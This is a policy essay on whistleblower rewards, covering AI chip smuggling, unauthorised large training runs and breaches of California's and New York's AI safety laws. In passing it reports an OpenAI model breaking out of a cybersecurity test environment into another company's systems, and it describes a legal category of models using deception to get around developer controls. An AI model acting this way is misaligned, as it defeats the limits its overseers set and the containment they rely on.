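In the largest known violation, the Chinese technology company Huawei got around US sanctions by ordering chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies, rather than by smuggling finished chips. It obtained more than 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing. According to IAPS, these were enough for more than a million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, far more than Chinese factories could supply at the time.

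The fraud came to light only when TechInsights took a Huawei chip apart, recognised that TSMC had made it and told TSMC. An outside monitor succeeded here without a licence or the promise of a bounty, but this would be hard to repeat with smuggled Nvidia chips. The Huawei chip was evidence of a violation because TSMC was not supposed to make it. A smuggled Nvidia chip shows only that Nvidia made it, which is not in dispute. Its serial number might lead investigators to the first buyer, but that buyer could blame the next one.

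TSMC may have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more. IAPS says the people who discovered the violation could have earned $300 million if the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act had been law. They probably would have earned nothing under the version the Senate later passed. That version pays only individuals, so TechInsights, the company whose analysts found the violation, could not have claimed an award. The analysts could have claimed one only for information the government did not already have from another source, and TSMC told the government first. To have a chance at the $300 million, they would have had to go to BIS before anyone told TSMC.

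### What the Senate passed

The Senate approved the bill unanimously on 20 May 2026. Under the text in the U.S. Congress record, anyone, including foreigners, may report an export violation and claim a reward, except federal employees doing their jobs and people on certain US sanctions and export blacklists. The bill does not exclude people who took part in the smuggling, which is sensible because they often have the best evidence.

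As in the SEC's programme, the information would have to be original and provided voluntarily. To receive a reward, the whistleblower would have to submit it under penalty of perjury. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open a formal investigation. It would then have to update the whistleblower at least every 90 days, although Senator Mark Warner's office says every 30. BIS could ban people who repeatedly submitted reports that were not credible.

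The Commerce Secretary would set the reward at between 10 and 30 per cent of the fine that the government collects, depending on how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was. The Secretary could discourage insiders from waiting for the fine to grow by reducing the reward for late reports. Grunewald estimates that an insider who reported TSMC when it had made half the chips could have earned more than $150 million, or 30 per cent of a $500 million fine. By waiting until TSMC had made them all, she could have earned up to $300 million. But if the Secretary cut her share to 10 per cent for the delay, she would get only $100 million. With that cut, waiting would be profitable only if the fine more than tripled in the meantime.

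#### Compliance staff

The bill restricts rewards for people whose job is to find violations, such as employees of firms that conduct compliance checks or internal audits for the violator. They can claim a reward only in some circumstances, such as when they told the company at least 120 days earlier or reasonably believed that it was obstructing an investigation. They can also claim if they needed to stop conduct likely to cause "significant financial harm". That exception suits banking, but chip smuggling mainly harms national security. An auditor who discovers that servers will leave for China next week may therefore lose the reward by reporting promptly.

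The bill also bars rewards for information obtained by breaking federal or state criminal law, but the same exceptions apply. A hacker who broke into a reseller's email, told the company what he had found and waited 120 days could apparently still claim a reward. IAPS suggested that the exceptions in an earlier version of the bill were too broad. An investigator who broke into a warehouse in Malaysia could be imprisoned there but might still receive a reward, because the bill does not mention foreign criminal law.

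#### Protection and funding

People could report anonymously, including through a lawyer, but the Secretary could require them to reveal their identity before paying them. An employer who punished a whistleblower might have to give her the job back, pay twice her lost wages with interest and cover her legal costs. She would have to sue in an American court, which could enforce a judgment against a server maker in California but would struggle to do so against a reseller in Malaysia. The Commerce Department could also share a whistleblower's information with foreign police if their assurances of confidentiality satisfied the Secretary, though they might not satisfy a warehouse clerk whose boss has friends in the police.

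Fines from cases that whistleblowers started would go into a fund to pay for the rewards and the programme's costs. After paying all outstanding rewards, BIS could spend the rest on other export enforcement. IAPS had recommended against this because it would give BIS a financial reason to seek unjust penalties. The Senate kept the provision but required that, at the end of each year, any unspent money BIS didn't need for outstanding rewards go to the Treasury, which limits how much BIS can build up.

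The House has its own bill, which differs in several ways:

| | Text the Senate passed | House bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fine that qualifies | No minimum | More than $1 million |
| Whether the Secretary has to pay | "May" pay | "Shall" pay |
| Government hears first from someone else | No reward | Reward still possible if the whistleblower was the original source |
| Violations before the law passed | Not mentioned | Covered, if reported after it passed |
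| Kept in the fund each year | Enough for outstanding rewards | At least $100 million |

The House version is better for most whistleblowers. A clerk deciding whether to risk her job needs to know that the government will pay her if her information leads to a fine. The House version also protects an employee who goes to her manager first. Under the Senate text, she might lose the reward if the company then reported itself to BIS. The minimum fine is the House bill's main drawback, since it would give employees who know about small violations a reason to wait for larger ones.

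U.S. Congress records show that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the House bill by 43 votes to 1 in April. The committee passed it together with other export-control bills, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*. The Senate's bill reached the House in May, and officials held it "at the desk", meaning they had not sent it to a committee. At that point, the full House had not held a recorded vote on either bill.

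Whistleblowers can already earn rewards for some smuggling cases through the Treasury's financial crimes agency, FinCEN, and BIS encourages them to use FinCEN's programme. But the programme covers money laundering and sanctions violations, and it pays only if the Treasury or the Justice Department takes action, so a whistleblower gets no reward if BIS alone imposes a civil penalty.

### Fines that nobody can collect

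If an American distributor pays a $20 million fine in full, the employee who reported it receives between $2 million and $6 million.

If BIS imposes the same fine on a Malaysian shell company with $500,000 left in the bank, a person who supplies equally good evidence receives at most $50,000 to $150,000, and nothing if the owner empties the account before BIS collects. BIS can still stop the company from buying American goods, but the owner can open another company.

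IAPS acknowledges that AI chip smuggling often seems to involve small resellers of this kind. It replies that the main server makers and distributors usually have headquarters in the United States, and that many foreign companies have American assets or customers. This partly answers the objection. A distributor would probably check its customers more carefully if its own employees could earn millions by reporting sales to an obvious front, and the shell company would find it harder to get servers. But a careful smuggler can deceive an honest distributor, and then only the shell company has knowingly broken the rules.

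The Senate bill also offers no reward for forfeited property, which may be the most valuable thing a whistleblower can deliver. It creates the programme to reward information that leads to fines or forfeiture, but the part that sets the rewards mentions only fines. Privateers could profit from the sale of ships they captured. But if a dock worker's tip let officials seize $100 million worth of servers before they left for China, and the shell company that owned them paid no fine, the worker would apparently earn nothing.

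Congress could pay a fixed sum for tips about penniless smugglers out of other violators' fines. A $20 million fine with a 20 per cent reward leaves $16 million, enough to pay 32 people $500,000 each for such tips. This would also make it profitable to stage a violation, because a smuggler could set up an empty company, let it break the rules and have a friend report it for $500,000. IAPS considers staging highly unlikely, but its reasoning assumes that each reward comes only from a penalty the reported wrongdoer has paid.

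Paying monitors a share of the seized goods would be safer, because someone who staged a $100 million shipment to earn 10 per cent of it would lose the other $90 million. It would also reward people for reporting early, since officials can't seize servers that are already in China.

### What licensed firms could add

Neither bill would pay a licensed monitoring firm, because both define a whistleblower as an individual or a group of individuals. A firm's investigators could perhaps claim awards in their own names and share the money with their employer. But if the firm had inspected a data centre as the centre's compliance auditor, the investigators would face the restrictions on compliance staff. Congress would have to pass another law to create licensed monitors.

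Such firms would be most useful for work that no single insider can do. An employee knows about her own company's shipments, but a firm could compare shipping records, company registers and data-centre inventories from several countries. It might discover that four customers of different distributors had the same owner, and that none of them had a building large enough for the servers they had bought. BIS would then know whose emails to request, though these findings would not prove that a distributor knew about the diversion.

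A monitoring firm would struggle to recover the cost of this work from bounties. If it spends $300,000 on each investigation and proves a violation in one out of ten, it needs $3 million from each success to break even. BIS would have to collect $10 million from each violator if the firm's share were 30 per cent, and $30 million if it were 10 per cent. The latter is more than the median annual penalty total since 2011. More monitoring would presumably bring in more penalties. But a firm that expected to find mostly shell companies would want a retainer, as would one that expected to deter smuggling, because successful deterrence would leave few fines to share.

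#### Powers abroad

An American licence would not let a firm enter a data centre in Malaysia. The firm could ask questions, buy records and watch a warehouse from the street, as far as local law allowed. To get inside, it would need the host government's permission or a contract in which the buyer agreed to inspections as a condition of sale. The contract seems easier to arrange, but it would cover only the first buyer unless it also bound later buyers.

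The Singapore case suggests that local police are more useful than foreign investigators. Police can arrest people and search their offices once they have a reason to start. A licensed firm could give its evidence to them as well as to BIS. The firm would need assurance that it could still claim its bounty if Singapore imposed the punishment, because only American fines count under the Senate's rules for individuals.

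#### Secrecy and duplicated work

An investigation into a smuggling network can take years, and BIS will not want to tell private firms whom it is watching. Several firms may therefore investigate the same reseller without knowing that BIS already is, and one of them may warn the smuggler by asking a careless question. Under a rule like the Senate's, they would also earn nothing for telling BIS what it already knew. Someone who discovered Megaspeed's name in 2025 would have been too late to earn a reward for it, though new evidence about its warehouses might still have qualified.

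BIS could assign each firm a list of old shipments to trace, leaving out any that its own agents were working on. This would prevent most of the duplicated work, but a clever firm could guess from the gaps which shipments BIS was investigating. Assigning the same shipment to two firms would waste some money but make it harder for a smuggler to buy their silence, which seems worth the expense for the largest shipments.

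The firms would also build up records of where advanced chips are, and smugglers and foreign spies would want those records. A person who sells one tip to BIS doesn't create this risk. The more a government relies on licensed firms to combine records, the more it has to spend checking their staff and computers.

### Location checks

If chips' locations could be verified remotely, monitors would have less to look for. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) describes a method that uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server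 and can't be in mainland China. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because the connection may just be slow.

The Chip Security Act, another US bill, could make such checks compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). In November, members of Congress were negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism" that helps show whether someone has diverted them. The department could choose location checks, periodic inspections of the buyer's premises or another method.

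Rehman, who has no legal training, rightly objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a buyer who knew the date could move hardware before the inspector arrived. A smuggler might also borrow servers for the day to replace those it had sold. Licensed firms could inspect at short notice for a fixed fee, with a bonus for finding that chips were missing. Nvidia has developed its own anti-smuggling technology, Fleet Intelligence, although Huang told the Senate that "no company alone can stop smuggling."

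Good location checks would make much outside monitoring unnecessary. If most chips responded every day, a server that stopped responding would be noticed without anyone reporting it. Investigators would still need insiders to explain who had taken it and who had known. The checks would also make bounties for new shipments cheaper, since a monitor could start with a list of chips that had stopped responding, much as a bail agent starts with the name of a client who has missed court.

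Two large gaps would remain. Rahman notes that these methods don't exist on current hardware and that manufacturers can't add them to chips that lack suitable firmware, the built-in software that controls a device. Chips already smuggled will therefore stay hidden for the rest of their useful lives. Location checks also don't detect remote access, since a chip in Malaysia can pass the check while working for a barred Chinese company. Paying for tips makes most sense in these two areas, and for remote access they will have to come mainly from data-centre employees.

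### Rewards for reporting unauthorised training

Some rules and proposals limit what people may do with chips they lawfully own. They apply to AI models trained with more than a certain number of calculations. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations above 10²⁵ calculations, and California's SB 53 imposes transparency and incident-reporting duties above 10²⁶. A proposed international agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ and require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips.

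Regulators can find a huge data centre from its electricity use or by satellite. Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines whether a developer could avoid detection by spreading the work over many small sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then the sites combine their results over an ordinary internet connection. With 34 sites of 16 chips each, the developer needs about 2.7 times as many calculations as in a single data centre for the same result.

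It is still affordable, at least for the lower limits:

| Limit | Sites needed | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (proposed international ban) | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ (EU AI Act) | 34 | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ (California's SB 53) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

These figures come from a simulation based on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. The estimate for 34 sites therefore requires much less extrapolation than the one for 4,706.

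Rahman recommends a reward programme for reports of unauthorised training, modelled on the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. The argument is that a scattered operation needs more people to buy, install and repair the equipment, and any of them could report it. If each of *n* workers has an independent chance *r* of doing so, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If each site has one worker and each worker has a 1 per cent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 2 per cent for two sites, 29 per cent for 34 and almost 100 per cent for 4,706. The paper also proposes requiring owners to register clusters with a lot of memory, which would force developers to use about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. With 170 sites instead of 34, the chance of a report would rise from 29 to 82 per cent.

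This argument is weaker if the workers don't know what they are part of, and they may not. A technician who looks after 16 chips in an office sees what looks like a small, lawful cluster, and would have no reason for suspicion unless he knew about the other sites or the model. The engineers who run the training do know, but there may be no more of them than in an ordinary data centre. A large reward could still encourage technicians to ask questions, but it would also bring in reports about lawful clusters.

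Existing fines would not pay for a large reward. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, so an engineer who ended a well-paid career by reporting a violation would get at most $300,000 from a share of 10 to 30 per cent. If the programme copied the House bill's requirement that the fine exceed $1 million, she would get nothing. The hardware is a better source of money, because hiding $31 million worth of training chips is harder than emptying a shell company's bank account. If a court could order the chips forfeited and they sold at their original price, a 10 per cent share would be $3.1 million.

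Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private developers but not very effective against governments. An engineer in a secret state laboratory would have to get the information, and probably her family, out of the country before she could use the reward.

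## Paying for detected AI misuse

Suppose a user sets an AI model to attack hospital computers and leaves it unsupervised, and 60 patients die. The attack is the user's crime, but if the company that runs the model learns what happened and tells nobody, it may also have broken a legal duty to report the incident. A bounty would probably do little to catch the user, but it might help expose the company.

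### Why users make poor targets

The hospital attacker may have opened his account under a false name from a country that won't extradite him. If the police find him, he may have no money, and his victims have a better claim than a bounty hunter to whatever he has.

The best evidence against someone who misuses an AI model is in the AI company's private logs. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about thirty organisations. Anthropic found the campaign in its own records. An investigator at one of the targets might have noticed an intrusion, but would have struggled to show which model had helped with it.

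Fraud is even harder to trace to a model. A fraudulent email doesn't show which model wrote it, and any of a dozen could have. Criminals can also download some models and run them on their own computers, and then no company has logs. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster used AI, so a government that wants more tips about fraud could pay for them without asking informers to prove that AI was involved.

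### What California and New York require of developers

Two state laws give AI companies duties that are easier to enforce: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) and New York's RAISE Act. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Both laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but the main penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

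| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Who could notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Anyone |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | State officials |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours | Mostly insiders |
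| Report an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Mostly insiders |
| Follow its own framework and make no false statements about it | Yes | Yes | Mostly insiders |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | – |

To prove that the company in the hospital case reported late, a prosecutor would mainly need an email showing when its staff learned of the attack and the state's record of when the report arrived. California's 15 days begin when the developer "discovers" the incident, which gives the developer a reason not to investigate closely. New York's deadline is harder to avoid because, under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours also begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

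Regulators hardly need bounties to find the breaches that are easiest to prove. An official can check online whether a company has published its framework, for example. Monitors paid per violation would probably start with these breaches anyway, because proving them takes so little work.

Hidden incidents are a better use for rewards, but the definition of an incident is narrow. Both laws list four kinds:

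- access to or theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if this causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in specified ways, such as an unsupervised cyberattack
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

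The 60 deaths at the hospitals would qualify, but a scam that cost one pensioner her savings would not. Neither would the theft of a model's weights if nobody was hurt. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

The definition can be hard to apply, as a recent case shows. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. If nobody got hurt, the breakout would count only under the fourth category. Lawyers could argue about whether the model had used deception and whether the evaluation was designed to provoke such behaviour. An employee whose reward depended on the answer would be taking a considerable risk.

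Both states also exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so an outsider who discovers an incident can't tell whether the company has already reported it. Both laws let members of the public report incidents, but officials don't have to review those reports and nobody gets a reward. Only the state attorney general can sue for the main penalties, so private citizens can't bring the equivalent of a qui tam suit.

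No official figures yet show how well this works. California's first report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later. Both laws may also face a federal challenge, because the White House has issued an executive order to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

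### What a share of the fine would be worth

Neither law pays whistleblowers. If New York paid them the usual 10 to 30 per cent of a fine, the maximum fine for a first violation would produce a reward of $100,000 to $300,000. The amendment cut the legislature's original fines by 90 per cent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

| Maximum fine | Reward at 10% | Reward at 30% |
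|---|---|---|
| $1 million (first violation) | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| $3 million (later violations) | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| $10 million (first violation, before the amendment) | $1 million | $3 million |
| $30 million (later violations, before the amendment) | $3 million | $9 million |

An outside monitoring firm could not stay in business on the current amounts. If each investigation costs $300,000, as in the earlier chip example, the firm would break even on first violations only if every investigation succeeded and brought the maximum fine and reward. If one in ten succeeded, it would need $3 million per success, the maximum reward for a first violation under the original law.

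Insiders can investigate more easily but have more to lose. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A $300,000 reward would replace at most 15 per cent of such a loss. An employee who cares only about money will report only if her expected reward exceeds her expected loss. If she expects to lose $2 million and has an even chance of receiving 30 per cent of the fine, the fine has to exceed $13.3 million, which is more than even the original law allowed for a first violation.

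Raising the whistleblower's share would not solve the problem, since the entire $1 million fine is only half the value of Kokotajlo's equity. The fine is also just 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that might have to pay it. The New York Law Journal (2025) calls the stakes "modest".

New York could instead pay fixed rewards out of fees. The RAISE Act already makes large developers share the cost of the office that administers it, so the money would not depend on anyone breaking the law. However, a reward larger than the fine could lead people to stage violations. A large company would be unlikely to invite a public lawsuit for $2 million, but an employee responsible for sending incident reports to the state might miss a deadline on purpose and then claim the reward. The state should therefore pay nothing to anyone who caused the breach.

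The deadlines also give employees a reason to stay quiet. An employee who persuades her managers to report an incident on the second day prevents a violation and earns nothing. If she waits until the fourth day, New York's 72-hour deadline has passed and she has a violation to report. The state could remove this temptation by paying only employees who had raised the matter before the deadline, unless they had good reason to fear doing so. SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel for such warnings, but the developer has to update the employee only once a month, and by then California's 15-day deadline may have passed.

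### What thirty whistleblowers wanted

Money was not the main motive in most of the whistleblowing cases in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, by Ethan Beri of Oxford University and Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND. They drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and from the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker recorded 58 details about each one, using interviews, news reports and academic work.

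At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and eight had a financial one. Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, was the only one who might have acted for money alone. These figures are weak evidence of what rewards could achieve, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them.

Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers faced retaliation, a range that reflects cases with missing information. At least 20 per cent lost their jobs unfairly, and four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent and helped those of 17 to 30 per cent. Doubt that anyone would act on a report discouraged at least 12 of the whistleblowers, almost as many as the 13 who feared retaliation. Hiring enough investigators to act on reports may therefore encourage more people to come forward.

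Only four people sought anonymity, and two of them were later identified. Beri and Baker still recommend anonymous reporting, because cases involving anonymous people are less likely to become famous. However, anonymity may offer less protection in an AI company than in a large bank, because an employer can more easily identify the source if only five engineers know about an incident.

A more serious limitation than the sample's bias towards fame is that it includes only people who reported wrongdoing and eventually succeeded. The study therefore can't show what separates them from people who stayed silent or were ignored. Beri and Baker looked for information about colleagues who had said nothing, but found too little to publish. The sample is also small. Even if it were representative, eight cases out of 30 would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 12 to 46 per cent.

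They recommend paying AI whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty, or more if penalties are too low to make up for the careers whistleblowers may lose. They also suggest an advice service for people who aren't sure they have seen a violation. Such a service would be useful because the fourth category of incident is disputed.

### Protection without a reward

SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, or making them sign contracts that prevent such reports. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This matters because retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason,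 which she denies.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, says late amendments narrowed this group. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report legal violations, so "illusion" is too strong. But an engineer outside the group who reports a danger that breaks no law may have no protection. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause, although Sayidali and colleagues say that New York, unlike most states, also protects some reports that don't involve a legal violation.

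Federal law protects private-sector employees who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, but it doesn't cover most warnings about AI safety. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if it breaks no law. They could get their jobs back, along with lost pay and damages, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases, but they would not get a share of any fine.

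In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The bill was probably the proposal's best chance of becoming law. By September, Congress had almost run out of time to act on AI before the midterm elections (Everett and Gold (2026), *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate's had cleared committee (Cooper and Burke (2026), *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Congress was still negotiating the bill in November.

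The European Union takes reports of AI violations but pays no bounty for them. In November 2025, its AI Office opened an online tool for anonymously reporting breaches of the AI Act, and since 2 August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower rules have also protected people who report them. The EU's fines would be large enough to fund serious rewards. The maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models is 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in revenue, that is €300 million, and a 10 per cent reward would be €30 million.

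### Bounties that developers pay themselves

AI companies already pay outsiders who find weaknesses in their safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a general method of defeating the safeguards it was testing. OpenAI offered the same amount to the first approved researcher to find one that defeated its protections against biological misuse.

Developers pay these bounties to learn about weaknesses from researchers, so that they can fix them before anyone exploits them. Nobody has to prove that the developer broke a law. This makes the bounties well suited to preventing misuse by users, but they don't punish careless developers, and a developer that doesn't want to hear about its failures can choose not to offer one.

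Company bounty programmes can also keep information from the government. OpenAI required its researchers to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which is sensible while a weakness is unfixed. But if a researcher discovered that a company had ignored its own safety framework, which is a violation in both California and New York, a $25,000 payment in return for silence would work much like a side payment. SB 53's ban on contracts that prevent such reports covers certain employees but not outside researchers. Legislators could extend it to anyone who takes part in a bounty programme, so that researchers keep a weakness from the public but can still report a violation to officials.

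### Monitors who provoke violations

A monitor could also test a model's safeguards in the hope of earning a public bounty. Getting a model to give a forbidden answer does not prove a breach of SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither law requires safeguards to be perfect. Such an answer might be valuable evidence if it showed that the company had lied about its tests or ignored its own framework.

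A law that paid for each forbidden answer would be a mistake. Suppose a model complies with one harmful request in 10,000. A monitor that sent a million such requests would record about 100 violations and, at $1,000 each, earn $100,000. It could double its income by sending two million requests, although the model would be no more dangerous. The state should pay once for each underlying weakness, and only after its own staff have reproduced it.

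Tempting a person is more serious. A monitor might pose as a criminal online, persuade someone to use an AI model for fraud and then report that person. American courts recognise entrapment as a defence when the government induces a crime that the defendant was not already disposed to commit. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who ordered illegal material after government agents had spent 26 months sending him letters from invented organisations.

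The defence generally doesn't apply when the person doing the tempting is a private individual acting independently of the government. Courts might disagree about whether a licensed monitor worked for the government. The licence could avoid the question by forbidding monitors to propose crimes to real users. For tests of a company's safeguards, it could require monitors to register their plan with officials in advance, use only their own accounts, keep every request and response, and tell the company at once about any dangerous weakness. The company would need to know that such tests might happen, but not when.

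### Reading users' conversations

A monitor trying to find fraudsters directly would have to search the conversations of people who use AI for medical questions, legal problems and work. Very few of those conversations involve crimes, so most of the ones it flagged would probably be innocent. A monitor paid for each fraudster it found would still want to read as many conversations as possible.

American constitutional law may limit such searches even when a private organisation carries them out. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), an internet company's automatic filter flagged an image in a man's email, and the company forwarded the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. An analyst there opened the email and looked at the other attachments. A federal appeals court held that the Center, although nominally private, was acting as part of the government or on its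 behalf, so the constitutional limits on searches applied. A defendant could make the same argument about a monitor with a state licence to read conversations.

A monitor checking whether a company has met its own duties needs to see much less. In the hospital case, the monitor could compare the company's internal incident log with the reports the state received, without reading what any other user typed. The company could remove names and account details from the log first. If one conversation was essential evidence, an official could seek a court order for it.

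Rewards could also tempt a company's own staff to search user data for crimes to report. The state could refuse to pay for anything employees found by opening conversations they had no work reason to read. It should still let them report emergencies, such as a planned attack, without a reward.
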